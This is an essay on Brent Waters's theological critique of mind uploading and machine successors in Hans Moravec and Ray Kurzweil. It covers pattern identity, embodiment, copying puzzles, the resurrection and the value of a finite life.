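# Brent Waters's critique of mind uploading and machine successors in Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil

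## What Moravec and Kurzweil forecast, and why Waters answered them

Brent Waters is an American Christian ethicist who has written since the mid-2000s against the hope that technology will free people from their bodies and eventually from death. That hope belongs to transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human ability. Waters usually calls it posthumanism. His main examples are Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in the 1980s that people would move their minds into machines and that robots would outgrow humanity. Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google, expects humans to merge with artificial intelligence (AI) by about 2045. Waters thinks that both men misdescribe what a human being is, and that their hopes can do harm even if no human mind is ever moved into a machine.

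### Waters and his writings

Waters worked as a campus minister in Iowa and a university chaplain in California before he took a doctorate at Oxford. In 2001 he joined Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary in Evanston, Illinois, where he held a chair in Christian social ethics. He retired on 1 July 2022 and is now professor emeritus, according to the seminary's *Ethics Professor, Rev. Dr. Brent P. Waters, Retires* (2022). The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity (CBHD) lists him as a Senior Fellow in its profile, *Brent Waters, DPhil*.

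Waters first set out the critique at book length in *From Human to Posthuman* (2006). *This Mortal Flesh*, which Baker Publishing Group dates to September 2009, applies the doctrine of the Incarnation (God taking on human flesh in Jesus Christ) to bioethics. The essay "The Future of the Human Species" began as a lecture in July 2007 and appeared in the journal *Ethics & Medicine* in 2009; CBHD (2010) then put it online. In "Whose Salvation? Which Eschatology?" (2011), Waters treated transhumanism and Christianity as competing religions of salvation. Waters (2013) adapted that chapter for a Lutheran theological journal in *Man Reconstructed*. He then published the book *Christian Moral Theology in the Emerging Technoculture* (2014) and the essay "Willful Control and Controlling the Will" (2017).

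### Moravec's forecast

Moravec based his timetable on an estimate of the retina's computing power. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals some ten detections of an edge or a movement every second. A robot's vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) Moravec put the brain at roughly 100 trillion instructions per second. Ten years earlier he had used a smaller multiplier and estimated 10 trillion. A tenfold error shifts his dates by only a few years as long as computers double in power every year or two.

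Much more depends on Moravec's assumption that robots with enough computing power will gain human abilities. He admitted that researchers might someday find a skill that robots could not acquire even on hardware equal to a brain, but he saw no sign of one. So he expected robots with the mind of a lizard by 2010, then robots that learn like mice, then monkey-like machines that rehearse their actions in an inner simulation and have "a kind of consciousness". He expected robots to reach human intellect by 2040 and surpass people well before 2050.

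In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) presented mind uploading (running the information in a brain on a computer or robot, which is supposed to let the person continue) as his answer to the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake us. He did not want to be a spectator to that future. He thought genetic engineering was a poor alternative because a redesigned human would still consist of protein, which tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures, and would still think with neurons that switch less than a thousand times per second. Transplanting the brain into a robot body would leave the slow brain in charge, so he concluded that the mind itself had to leave the brain.

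Moravec (1989) describes the operation in *After Life*, an article he adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988). The patient lies fully awake, with only the skull anaesthetised, beside a computer that does not yet have a program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and detect the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general knowledge of how human brains work to write a program that models this layer, then adjusts the program until its signals almost match those of the tissue.

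The patient then tests the simulation by holding down a button, which makes electrodes override the neurons so that the simulation takes over from the layer. The patient should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty, and the patient never loses the train of thought. The surgeon then lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient looks out from a new artificial body.

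The slowness makes the procedure much more persuasive, since the patient does not seem to die at any single step. But Moravec did not think the slowness was necessary. He was equally content with one quick scan, or with a portable computer that monitors its owner for years and takes over at death, because he held that a person is a pattern and survives wherever the pattern does.

In Moravec's account, the new mind can run a thousand times faster after the transfer, travel between planets as a laser signal and keep copies on tape in case of accidents. It can also exchange memories with other minds. This is a strange prospect for anyone who wanted the operation in order to go on living, because he wrote that in the long run people would mostly remember other people's experiences, and life, death and identity would lose their present meaning.

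In a passage of *Mind Children* reproduced on organism.earth, Moravec predicted that machines would learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, after which culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. In *Robot* (1999), he called these machines "children of our minds" and supposed that they would share our goals and values. In *The Senses Have no Future* (1997), he wrote that biological humans could either become robots or retire "into obscurity". The robots would spread through space and turn matter into finer and finer computing parts, until thought almost wholly replaced physical activity. Waters finds the same ending in *Robot*, where Moravec called it the "Omega Point".

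Moravec thought that even uploaded humans would soon be unable to compete with AIs. A human mind needs at least the illusion of a body, and maintaining it would take resources that streamlined software could use for other things. To keep up, an uploaded mind would have to replace its own processes with programs bought from the AIs, until it became an AI itself.

### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), he says that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for making the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. He applies this to both living things and technology. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year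 by the time he was writing. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is one doubling roughly every sixteen months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he had reported earlier.

The theologian Michael DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology*, objected that Kurzweil relied entirely on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Most experts, including Gordon Moore, did not expect it to hold forever. Kurzweil answers that Moore's law is one instance of a longer trend, which began before the transistor and which new technologies will continue after Moore's law ends. His account of the past is fair, but it does not guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time.

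Kurzweil's predicted dates have been steady. He told the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999, the year of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by 2029 a computer would do anything a human can do and pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough that a judge takes it for a person. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him repeating the forecast about the test in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects the Singularity, a change so deep that present minds cannot comprehend it, in about 2045. DeLashmutt understood Kurzweil to mean infinite progress, but Kurzweil now rejects that reading and calls the word a metaphor. He means that nanotechnology will connect the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and multiply its computing power millions of times.

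Kurzweil expected the people of 2045 to be today's people, greatly enhanced, rather than successors who replace us. He also expected independent machine minds, and DeLashmutt reports that he wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that they would consider themselves human. But he gave them a gentler role than Moravec did. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that people who refuse enhancement will hardly notice the change, except that the machines will seem to them like "transcendent servants". In Moravec's forecast, people who stay on Earth end up in obscurity, and those who leave gradually stop being human.

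Waters mostly treats the two men as one party, which makes his critique somewhat less precise. He argues in *The Future of the Human Species* that perfecting humankind would destroy it. Moravec comes close to accepting that outcome, since he thinks of the machine successors as our children and is glad to see them surpass us. Kurzweil denies that humankind would be destroyed, so Waters has to show that the enlarged being produced by merging with machines would no longer be human.

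### Biological, bionic and virtual immortality

Waters treats uploading as the last of several attempts to overcome death, and in *Man Reconstructed* he arranges them so that each makes up for the weakness of the one before. All of them run into the limit on how many times human cells can divide. The biologist Leonard Hayflick discovered this limit, which exists because the telomeres at the ends of the cells' DNA shorten with each division. The longest a person can live seems to be about 120 years.

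To achieve biological immortality, researchers would keep telomeres from shortening, prevent harmful mutations and strengthen the immune system. Waters gives the example of Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing who regards it as an engineering problem and thinks people will soon routinely live to 150 or 200.

If biology proves too hard to change, bionic immortality would come from replacing the parts that wear out. Synthetic blood vessels, artificial limbs, tiny robots that repair organs, and implants that protect memory would also wear out, but better versions could replace them indefinitely. Such a being could still die in an accident or be murdered.

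Virtual immortality is meant to deal with that last weakness. A device scans the brain, a computer stores the person's memories, experience and personality, and these are transferred to a robot or a virtual world. With several regularly updated backups, the process can continue indefinitely. Waters names Moravec and Kurzweil as the leaders of this approach, which he calls the most speculative of all.

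The scheme suits Moravec better than Kurzweil. Kurzweil's idea of a living brain with extra neurons in the cloud is partly bionic and partly virtual, and he has also co-written a book on staying healthy long enough to benefit from later inventions. Waters also describes uploading as the quick scan, leaving out the awake patient and the button, which are the part of Moravec's story that makes survival look most plausible.

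### Why answer a forecast that may never come true

Waters does not claim to know whether any of this will work. When Nigel Bovey asked him in *Posthumanism, technology and immortality* (2014) whether it was all fanciful, he said yes. But in *The Future of the Human Species* he gives two reasons for taking it seriously.

One reason Waters answers the forecasts is that they show how far technology already shapes ordinary life. People live mostly in manufactured surroundings and use medicine to control their behaviour and to repair or sculpt their bodies. Waters follows the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and the Canadian philosopher George Grant, who thought technology had become the modern way of being in the world rather than just a set of tools. Grant compared it to a package deal in which new ideas of what is good come with the equipment. Waters thinks Grant overstates how little choice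 this leaves, but he keeps the warning that a society that starts to remake human beings may find it very hard to stop. Asking what it would mean to become posthuman also requires asking what it means to be human, and Waters thinks any answer must now take technology into account.

His other reason is that what people believe about the future changes how they act now, even if that future is unlikely. Someone who expects a short and merry life, he says, will spend money freely now. In the same way, people who believe that they can and should master human nature will treat each other differently today. He quotes the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who wrote that people become posthuman "because they think they are posthuman".

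This second argument depends on people holding the belief, and Waters offers more signs that they do than measurements. He points in *Man Reconstructed* to the cyborg's success as a cultural icon, and he told Bovey that posthumanism was attracting imagination and investment. These suggest interest, perhaps a good deal of it, but a person can enjoy films about cyborgs without coming to despise the body. Still, if the forecasts matter because of how they affect people now, a missed date doesn't disprove the forecasters' influence or refute Waters's reply to it.

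### The argument of *From Human to Posthuman*

*From Human to Posthuman* (2006) gives the history behind all this, and Jennifer Baldwin's review in the religion-and-science journal *Zygon* follows the book chapter by chapter. Waters begins with the Enlightenment, when Europeans replaced faith in providence, God's guidance of history, with faith in progress. When progress disappointed them, they were left with process, or change with no destination. At that point, Waters argues, technique became an end in itself. If the world is fundamentally made of information, and information has no meaning of its own, then people may remake anything, including themselves. The modern goal of improving humans has given way to the postmodern goal of making creatures that are better than human.

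Waters doubts that secular critics can stop this. He concludes that neither Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics and warned of dehumanisation, nor the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who appealed to human dignity, will dissuade transhumanists. He thinks theology has a better chance because transhumanism rests on theological assumptions that its supporters do not acknowledge.

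Waters devotes a chapter to theologians who in his judgement have already conceded too much. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, taught that evolution was wrapping the earth in a layer of thought, the noosphere. The American Lutheran Philip Hefner describes the human being as a "created co-creator", whom God made to share in the work of creating. Arthur Peacocke, an English biochemist and priest, saw God's creativity in the open-ended processes of nature. Baldwin reports Waters's complaint that all three build an open future and a drive for mastery into their theology. Waters calls the result posthuman discourse in a "Christian dialect". A believer who holds that the universe is meant to become more and more mind, or that God has commissioned humans to continue creation, has little ground to object when an engineer offers to speed up the process.

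He adds that these theologians lack a Christology, an account of who Jesus Christ is and what he reveals about being human, and so can only soften the nihilism they meet. This criticism is hard on Teilhard, whose Omega Point, a name Moravec also uses, was the completion of cosmic history in Christ, as DeLashmutt points out. But Teilhard put Christ at the summit of an evolutionary ascent, whereas Waters judges any ascent by the man who was born, died and rose.

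That is the basis of the book's last two chapters. Drawing on the English theologian Oliver O'Donovan and on William Pollard, Waters tries to revive the idea of providence and argues that Christ reveals the origin and destiny of the world as God's creation. In his view, humans have limited dominion over the earth and find their freedom in obedience. He does not oppose technology as such, and would allow any advance that does not destroy the image of God in human beings. Baldwin admires his analysis but doubts his remedy would work. If the culture is as far gone as Waters believes, she argues, it will probably ignore an appeal to Christ and the last things. Her doubt matters even if his theology is true, because he wants Christians to offer the wider culture a vision that can compete with Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

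## Is a person a pattern of information? The argument from embodiment

The case for uploading depends on the claim that a person is a pattern and process, a view Moravec called pattern identity. In *Mind Children*, he identified himself with what his brain and body do rather than with the matter that does it, and wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." Uploading also needs substrate independence, the claim that a mind could run on any suitable material, not only living tissue. If both claims are true and a machine can copy the pattern accurately enough, a person whose pattern moves from a brain to a computer survives the move.

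The best support for pattern identity is that bodies constantly replace their own material. Kurzweil, in *Who am I + What am I*, argues that this happens quickly and that only his pattern persists. If someone is still the same person years later, after much of her matter has been replaced, those particular atoms can't be what makes her that person. Showing that the kind of material doesn't matter either requires a separate argument, because a body that replaces old carbon with new carbon is still a living human body.

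Substrate independence could also be true without pattern identity. Suppose a computer ran an exact model of a woman's brain, and the model was conscious and remembered her childhood. This would show that a mind can run on silicon, but not that she had moved into the computer, because she might still be sitting next to it.

In *Man Reconstructed*, Waters writes that Moravec and Kurzweil see the person as "a pattern of organized data" and the body as "merely a natural prosthetic hosting this pattern". This summary omits that Moravec defined the person as a process, which has to run, whereas data can simply be stored. He also located that process in the body as well as the head. This makes his definition more plausible, but it weakens the case for the operation he describes, in which a robot surgeon copies only the brain.

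*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Uploading requires an emulation, so a machine's ability to talk just like a dead person is not good evidence that the person survived.

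### A mind that grew up in a body

Waters makes his empirical reply while discussing Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who urges people to remake themselves according to an ideal they choose. More assumes that they would keep their subjectivity, the inner point of view from which they experience things. Waters objects that the mind develops together with the brain and the rest of the body. He thinks there is "at best, scant evidence" of what subjectivity would result if technology changed the link between mind and body.

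Waters claims only that nobody knows what an uploaded mind would experience, not that it would experience nothing. That is a good reason not to let a surgeon remove a healthy brain to upload the mind, but it doesn't refute pattern identity. A mind might need a body to form, yet later run on a machine that supplied the signals the body used to send. Similarly, a child needs other people to learn to speak, but an adult stranded alone on an island can still talk.

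Research on embodied cognition, the study of how the body shapes thought, goes further than Waters does. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract concepts from bodily ones. We speak of prices rising because we have seen the level in a glass rise as we fill it, and we call a friend warm because affection often comes with the warmth of touch. *The Disappearing Human* (2017) extends the argument to body chemistry, drawing on Candace Pert's work on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that affect mood. Both nerve cells and immune cells make them, and receptors for them line the intestine. The article concludes that the mind is spread through the whole body, and that a non-organic copy would lose a significant part of human identity.

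This evidence is a problem for anyone who thinks that a map of the neurons is a map of the person. It is less of a problem for uploading in general, because hormones and gut signals are also physical processes, and a larger model could include them. Moravec also intended the mind to have senses. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he starts with a harness that controls everything its wearer sees, hears, feels, smells and tastes, and connects the wearer to a distant robot with two camera eyes. An uploaded mind could receive similar signals, and it would also remember having had a body. People who go deaf late in life tend to keep the speech patterns they learned before, and bodily metaphors might last in the same way. Nobody knows how long they would last or whether an uploaded mind could form new ones.

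Brain emulation is still far from testing these arguments on a human being, and even a perfect emulation would leave open whether the person had survived. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, making a simulated body walk and groom itself. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections, which is a serious gap if memories are part of what makes a person. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method could yet record every signal from nearly all the neurons of any animal's brain at once, and that experts disagree about whether an emulation must include the body. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of emulating a brain with under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions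 of dollars. A mouse has 70 million neurons, and Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites an estimate of $7–21 billion just for people to check the map of their connections. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that full fly and zebrafish emulations are three to eight years away and that a human one, with 86 billion neurons, is probably a few decades away. A Stanford team wants to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data it will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

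### Two copies of one person

To map a brain's connections, researchers now have to preserve it chemically after death and cut it into very thin slices. If that remains true, the first human upload will resemble Moravec's quick scan more than his slow surgery. This raises an objection that Waters doesn't use in either *Man Reconstructed* or *The Future of the Human Species*, although it threatens pattern identity more seriously than his point about development does.

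Suppose a scanner copies the pattern of Anna's brain without harming her, and technicians start exact copies of it in two robots, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If having her pattern makes each robot Anna, then the robots are the same person, since two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But the robot in Paris sees rain while the one in Tokyo sees sun, and someone could destroy one and leave the other running, so they are plainly two individuals. Anna herself is still lying on the table, with a better claim to be Anna than either robot. So having her pattern is not enough to make someone Anna. Killing her during the scan would remove a competing claimant but change nothing about the robots.

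A defender could add that a copy is the original person only if no other copy exists. Then whether the robot in Paris is Anna would depend on whether somebody in Tokyo had pressed a switch, which is hard to believe. Another defence comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that identity is not what matters in survival. He thought that if someone will carry on my memories and character, that is about as good as living on, even if that person is not strictly me. Moravec is close to this view when he predicts that identity will lose its present meaning. The view is coherent, but anyone who accepts it gives up the promise "I am preserved", which made uploading attractive to people who are afraid to die.

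Kurzweil is less confident about this than Waters's summary suggests. In his answer to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he imagines a copy of himself, Ray 2, with all his memories. Kurzweil might not even know that Ray 2 existed, and their experiences would diverge from the moment of copying, so he concludes that Ray 2 is someone else. If technicians then destroyed the original, perhaps nobody would notice, but "it's nonetheless the end of me".

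Kurzweil then considers replacing his brain and body bit by bit. He infers that this would end him too, because it leaves a new Ray and no old one, just as copying him and destroying the original would. But his body is already replacing itself all the time, so he calls this a dilemma. If his reasoning is right, Moravec's patient does die on the operating table, but too gradually to notice. In the *Dialog from Chapter 7 of "The Singularity is Near"*, Kurzweil also asks why his consciousness belongs to this particular person, which he thinks may be the most important mystery about consciousness. No description of his pattern could answer that question, because Ray 2 would fit the same description.

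The doubtful step is the claim that two procedures are equivalent because they have the same result. A choir that replaces its singers one at a time over fifty years is still the same choir, but a new choir that copies its name, repertoire and voices is a different one. If people are like choirs, then an unbroken history matters, and gradual replacement might preserve someone whom a scan would merely copy. Waters could use that conclusion against virtual immortality, but it would probably help him less against bionic immortality, where the history never breaks.

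### The Incarnation and the resurrection of the body

Waters's own reason for tying the person to the body is theological. In the 2007 lecture that CBHD put online, he argues that Christians learn what a human being is by looking at Jesus Christ. In Christ, God took on flesh, suffered and died, and God then raised Christ in the body, leaving the tomb empty. Christians therefore hope to be saved as embodied creatures rather than from their bodies. Waters borrows the American ethicist Paul Ramsey's description of humans as "embodied souls and ensouled bodies". In *Man Reconstructed*, Waters adds that people give and receive life, and have fellowship with one another and with God, through their bodies.

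Waters's appeal to the resurrection will not persuade anyone who doubts it. Even for believers, it proves less than he needs, because it implies that bodies are good and that redeemed people will have them, but not that a body must consist of the flesh we have now. St Paul described the risen body as imperishable, which present bodies are not. The theologian Calvin Mercer, whose view *The Disappearing Human* discusses, reasons that since the risen body is so strange, a person could also exist in a cyborg or hybrid body. Mercer would welcome such a creature as the joint work of God and humans, provided that people created it by ethical means.

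Resurrection raises a copying problem too. Corpses decay, so what makes the risen person the one who died, and not a copy made by God, like Ray 2? John Polkinghorne, an English physicist and Anglican priest, gave an answer that sounds much like Moravec's. Closer To Truth's *Polkinghorne's Dual Aspect Monism* quotes him as saying of the soul, "The information-bearing pattern; that's the real me." In his view, the body carries this pattern and loses it at death, but God remembers it and will give it a new body. The philosopher of religion John Hick explains the idea as a formula for a person's whole structure, which God uses again in the next world. Hick points out in *Extract John Hick on Resurrection* that this goes beyond the belief of some theologians that the dead live on only in God's memory.

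If God's memory can store the pattern between death and resurrection, it is not obvious why a hard disk could not. Polkinghorne told Church Times that the Old Testament generally pictures people as animated bodies, not incarnated souls. He also insisted that the stored pattern has no awareness until God re-embodies it, but Moravec could say the same of a backup tape, which does nothing until a machine runs it. The better reply is that Christians trust God to raise the person who died, not to make duplicates. The person's identity would then depend on God's faithfulness as well as on the pattern. Waters could take this line, but in these two essays he never explains what makes the risen person the same as the one who died. A Christian who agrees with Polkinghorne needs an objection to uploading other than that it treats people as patterns.

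Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, do not object to the idea that information is basic to reality. They trace the word back to medieval philosophers, who thought of a form as shaping matter from within. For Thomas Aquinas, the soul is the form of the body, the principle that makes this matter a living human being. Burdett and Leung criticize transhumanists for treating matter as a husk and information as something to extract from it. On Aquinas's view, a person has a form but is not a form that happens to be stored in flesh. Aquinas denied that a soul alone was the whole person, but he did think that the soul outlasts the body, so even he didn't tie the two together as tightly as Ramsey's phrase suggests.

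### The Manichean comparison

Waters thinks the wish to leave the body revives an old heresy. The Manicheans, followers of the third-century prophet Mani, taught that matter was evil and that a good soul was trapped in it. In the CBHD lecture, Waters illustrates their complaint with his own boyhood. He willed himself to be a major league pitcher, but he did not have the body for a blazing fastball. Manicheans of every age, he says, long for rescue from bodies that frustrate them like this, and virtual immortality promises that rescue. He concludes that the whole project grows out of "hatred and loathing of the body", and that better health and longer lives are only an interim strategy until people can upload.

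This is unfair to much of what Moravec and Kurzweil say. Both think that minds are physical processes, which no Manichean believed. Wanting to improve the body also does not necessarily mean hating it. Moravec's patient wakes up in a new body, and Kurzweil has worked hard to keep his present one healthy. The Transhumanist FAQ, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited, says that uploaded people could have virtual bodies with which to eat, drink and have sex.

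Waters has a better case if he charges Moravec and Kurzweil with indifference to the body. A writer in The New Atlantis jokingly compares uploading to a voodoo priest's capturing a soul and imprisoning it in a doll. The comparison works because uploaders, although they are materialists, don't care which matter a person is made of. *The Disappearing Human* concedes that transhumanists, unlike the ancient Gnostics, do not believe in a divine spark, but argues that they share the Gnostics' hope of escaping the body. That is hard to deny of Moravec, who imagines a distant future of almost pure thought, but it is much less true of Kurzweil.

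Waters worries most about how such beliefs affect behaviour. If people see the body as only a prison or a poor tool of the will, he argues, they will find it easier to justify neglecting and abusing it. He sees a sign of this in how people already treat the human body, especially unborn life, as a commodity to use at will. He does not accuse transhumanists of approving of cruelty. Following Hannah Arendt, he thinks evil comes more often from thoughtlessness than from malice. He also admits that calling an idea heretical does not prove it false.

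Waters gives no evidence that people who believe in pattern identity treat bodies worse than others do. They might treat their own bodies better, because anyone who hopes to be uploaded in 2045 has to stay alive until then. The danger is more plausible for other people's bodies. If memory and personality are what matter in a person, it is harder to say why a patient with advanced dementia, who has lost much of both, deserves the same care as before. Moravec's theory does not imply that the patient deserves less, because it defines survival and not worth. But someone who took "mere jelly" as a guide to worth could easily conclude that the patient does.

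Burdett (2021), in *Incarnation, Posthumanism and Performative Anthropology*, gives a different account of how the harm might spread. He agrees with Waters that posthumanism is already common, but he thinks that habits shape people more than beliefs do. He compares a 2005 photograph of a crowd in St Peter's Square, which shows no lit screens, with one from 2013, which shows thousands as the faithful watch a new pope through their phones. He thinks Christians should respond with bodily practices of their own, above all the Eucharist. An account based on habit does not have to show that phone users have read Moravec. It also has a weaker link with uploading, since people may film a pope to remember having been there in person.

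### The charge of contradiction

In the same lecture on CBHD's site, Waters retells "The Birthmark", a story by Nathaniel Hawthorne. A scientist marries a woman whose only flaw is a small mark on her cheek, and he gives her potions to remove it. The mark finally fades, and at that moment she dies. Waters thinks the transhumanists are making the scientist's mistake. They want humans to reach their full potential, for which humans must get rid of their bodies, but the body is part of what makes them human. The project therefore destroys what it set out to perfect. (Waters also calls this a death wish for the species.)

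It is a contradiction only for someone who wants the perfected beings to be human, and Moravec did not insist on that. In *Uploading*, Filiss, a hostile critic, quotes him as conceding that the bodiless minds of a later stage "could in no sense be considered any longer human", and adds, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." This is a sharper objection than Waters's. If uploaded minds must turn into AIs to compete, as Moravec predicted, little of the original pattern will remain, and by his own test the person who was uploaded would eventually no longer exist.

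Moravec could answer that an adult's mind has little in common with the infant mind it grew from, yet nobody calls growing up a death. If a person can survive slow change, they might stop being human and still be the same person. Kurzweil would deny that they had stopped being human. To answer him, Waters needs a reason to think that being human requires the kind of body we have now, and he can't get one from the facts about how minds develop. He appeals instead to what he thinks bodies are for. He says transhumanists want to strip away the vulnerability and imperfection that allow humans to be humane as well as human. If he is right, people would lose something by uploading even if they all survived.

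## Is a finite life good? Mortality, birth and the wish for perfection

Waters thinks people would lose something good if they stopped dying. In *Man Reconstructed*, he defines a human being as "first and foremost a creature", and a finite and mortal one. A finite creature can't be everywhere or do everything. Waters counts both finitude and mortality as goods, to which people should consent.

In *The Robot as Person*, the ethicist Amy DeBaets (2012) reconstructs Waters's reasoning, mostly from *This Mortal Flesh*. Waters starts from the belief that life is a gift God entrusts to people, who should look after it on God's terms and not turn it into something else. The gift comes as a body of flesh, which has limited abilities and wears out. In Christ, God accepted these limits, including death. Waters takes from O'Donovan the idea that, by raising Christ, God vindicated creation, confirming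 that it is good and has an order people ought to respect. Waters concludes that finitude and mortality belong to that order, and that people are free when they live within it.

The step from Christ's death to the goodness of mortality needs more support. Christ also suffered pain, yet DeBaets quotes Waters as saying that "pain, suffering, and unhappiness are not goods to be pursued." So a condition doesn't become good just because Christ shared it. Waters could say that mortality, unlike pain, was part of creation from the start. DeBaets reports that Waters does not see mortality as a result of the Fall, humanity's first turn to sin, and that he thinks evolution requires one generation to make way for the next. But evolution also gave us pain, so it can't explain why he treats the two differently. Many Christians would also reject his view of the Fall, because St Paul wrote that death came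 into the world through sin.

Waters defends the link between limits and freedom with examples from family life. In the 2007 lecture that CBHD (2010) posted, he says that people are free to marry only if they limit their intimacy to one other person, and free to be parents only if they restrain their own interests for their children. This is true of promises, but people choose to make promises and don't choose to be mortal, and a vow could bind two people for six hundred years as well as for sixty.

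### How much longer life Waters would accept

Waters is more open to technology than his praise of limits suggests. He accepts medicine that relieves pain, and in 2017 he wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with extending life. Like Paul, he calls death the final enemy. He also does not use the familiar argument that an endless life would be dull, writing, "I think I could find plenty of ways to amuse myself."

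Waters objects to treating finitude and death as nothing but obstacles for the human will to overcome. His objection is to an attitude, so it gives little guidance about actual treatments. A woman who takes a drug to reach 85 may have the same attitude to death as one who takes a drug to reach 185.

Nick Bostrom (2005), in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, makes fun of people who praise mortality. A dragon eats thousands of old people every day, and the king runs trains to deliver them. When engineers propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality declares that finitude is "a blessing for every individual". Then a small boy whose grandmother was taken by the dragon shouts that the dragon is bad. Bostrom argues that counselling acceptance made sense when nobody could do anything about ageing, but that it now holds up research that could save lives.

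In the lecture on CBHD's site, Waters comes close to the adviser's words when he urges people to accept mortality "as a blessing rather than curse". But the adviser also says that humans fulfil their nature by being eaten, and Waters would not call death a fulfilment. The fable also makes the choice easy, because killing the dragon leaves the people otherwise unchanged. That fits an anti-ageing drug much better than uploading. Waters does call death an enemy, though, so he needs to explain to the boy when people should stop fighting it.

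Max More says in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that being dead is nothing at all, and so nothing to be afraid of. He still thinks death is bad, because it ends a person's ability to experience, create and explore. Waters can answer that these goods are not the highest ones, but he can hardly deny that they are goods, since he expects to enjoy some of them himself if he lives on.

DeBaets criticises Waters from within theology. She says he romanticises embodiment, and that by telling people to embrace their fate he drifts towards political quietism, the acceptance of suffering that people ought to fight. In a note she grants that he neither celebrates suffering nor rejects technology, but she finds little in his system to explain why he doesn't. The charge of quietism is only partly fair, because Waters also says that accepting limits is not the same as "stoic resignation" and that churches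 have a ministry of healing. But he writes about human limits in general, and some limits come from other people rather than from creaturely life, as when a man dies at forty because he can't afford insulin. DeBaets makes a similar point when she uses scholarship on Black women under slavery to argue that theologians must attend to how differently people experience constraint. Waters could accept this without giving up his main claim if he said which limits he means.

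### "Rappaccini's Daughter"

In the lecture, Waters uses another story by Hawthorne to show what people might lose by becoming invulnerable. Dr Rappaccini grows poisonous plants and has fed their poisons to his daughter Beatrice since birth. No disease can harm her, but her touch is deadly. She and a medical student, Giovanni, fall in love but cannot kiss or even hold hands. Her father secretly begins to poison Giovanni too, so that she will have a companion. Giovanni is appalled when he finds out and gets an antidote from one of Rappaccini's rivals. Beatrice insists on drinking it first, and it kills her.

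Waters draws three lessons from this story in his lecture. Invulnerability deprived Beatrice of the closeness that makes a life human, her father's treatment was irreversible, and nobody can know whether two poisonous lovers would have had a good life together. The warning about irreversibility applies well to Moravec's operation, in which the surgeon discards the brain. The story is less useful as an argument against resisting death. Beatrice is lonely because she endangers other people, but real immunity usually makes people safer to be near, as vaccination does for a nurse. Rappaccini also never asked Beatrice or Giovanni for consent, and a reader could blame him for that while still wanting a cure for ageing.

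Waters also makes a broader point about vulnerability. He thinks people learn to trust one another because they are fragile and need help, and that loving someone means risking unhappiness. This is plausible, but people who lived for centuries could still lose a friend, fail at their work or have their hearts broken. Only complete invulnerability would remove these risks, and even Moravec's backup copies don't offer that.

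### Pelagius, Nietzsche and the perfect self

In his lecture, Waters compares transhumanism with older errors, including the Manichean contempt for the body and the heresy of Pelagius, whom St Augustine opposed. Pelagians denied that Adam's fall had corrupted human nature. They thought that people could choose the good without God's help and could even will themselves to be perfect. In Waters's view, transhumanists share this belief and add technology to it.

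Waters fears that people who seek perfection become intolerant of the imperfect. His evidence comes from *The Perfectibility of Man* by the philosopher John Passmore. The ideal of perfection has changed many times, from contemplation and virtue to revolution and eugenics. Passmore found that whenever one of these ideals took hold, hostility grew towards people who could not or would not reach it. Waters adds that movements that seek perfection often borrow the language of medicine, as eugenicists did when they spoke of public hygiene. He does not say that transhumanists want such intolerance.

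The comparison of transhumanists with Pelagius is only partly right. Pelagius thought human nature was already good enough, whereas transhumanists think it needs repair. In this they are closer to Augustine, although he expected the repair to come from God.

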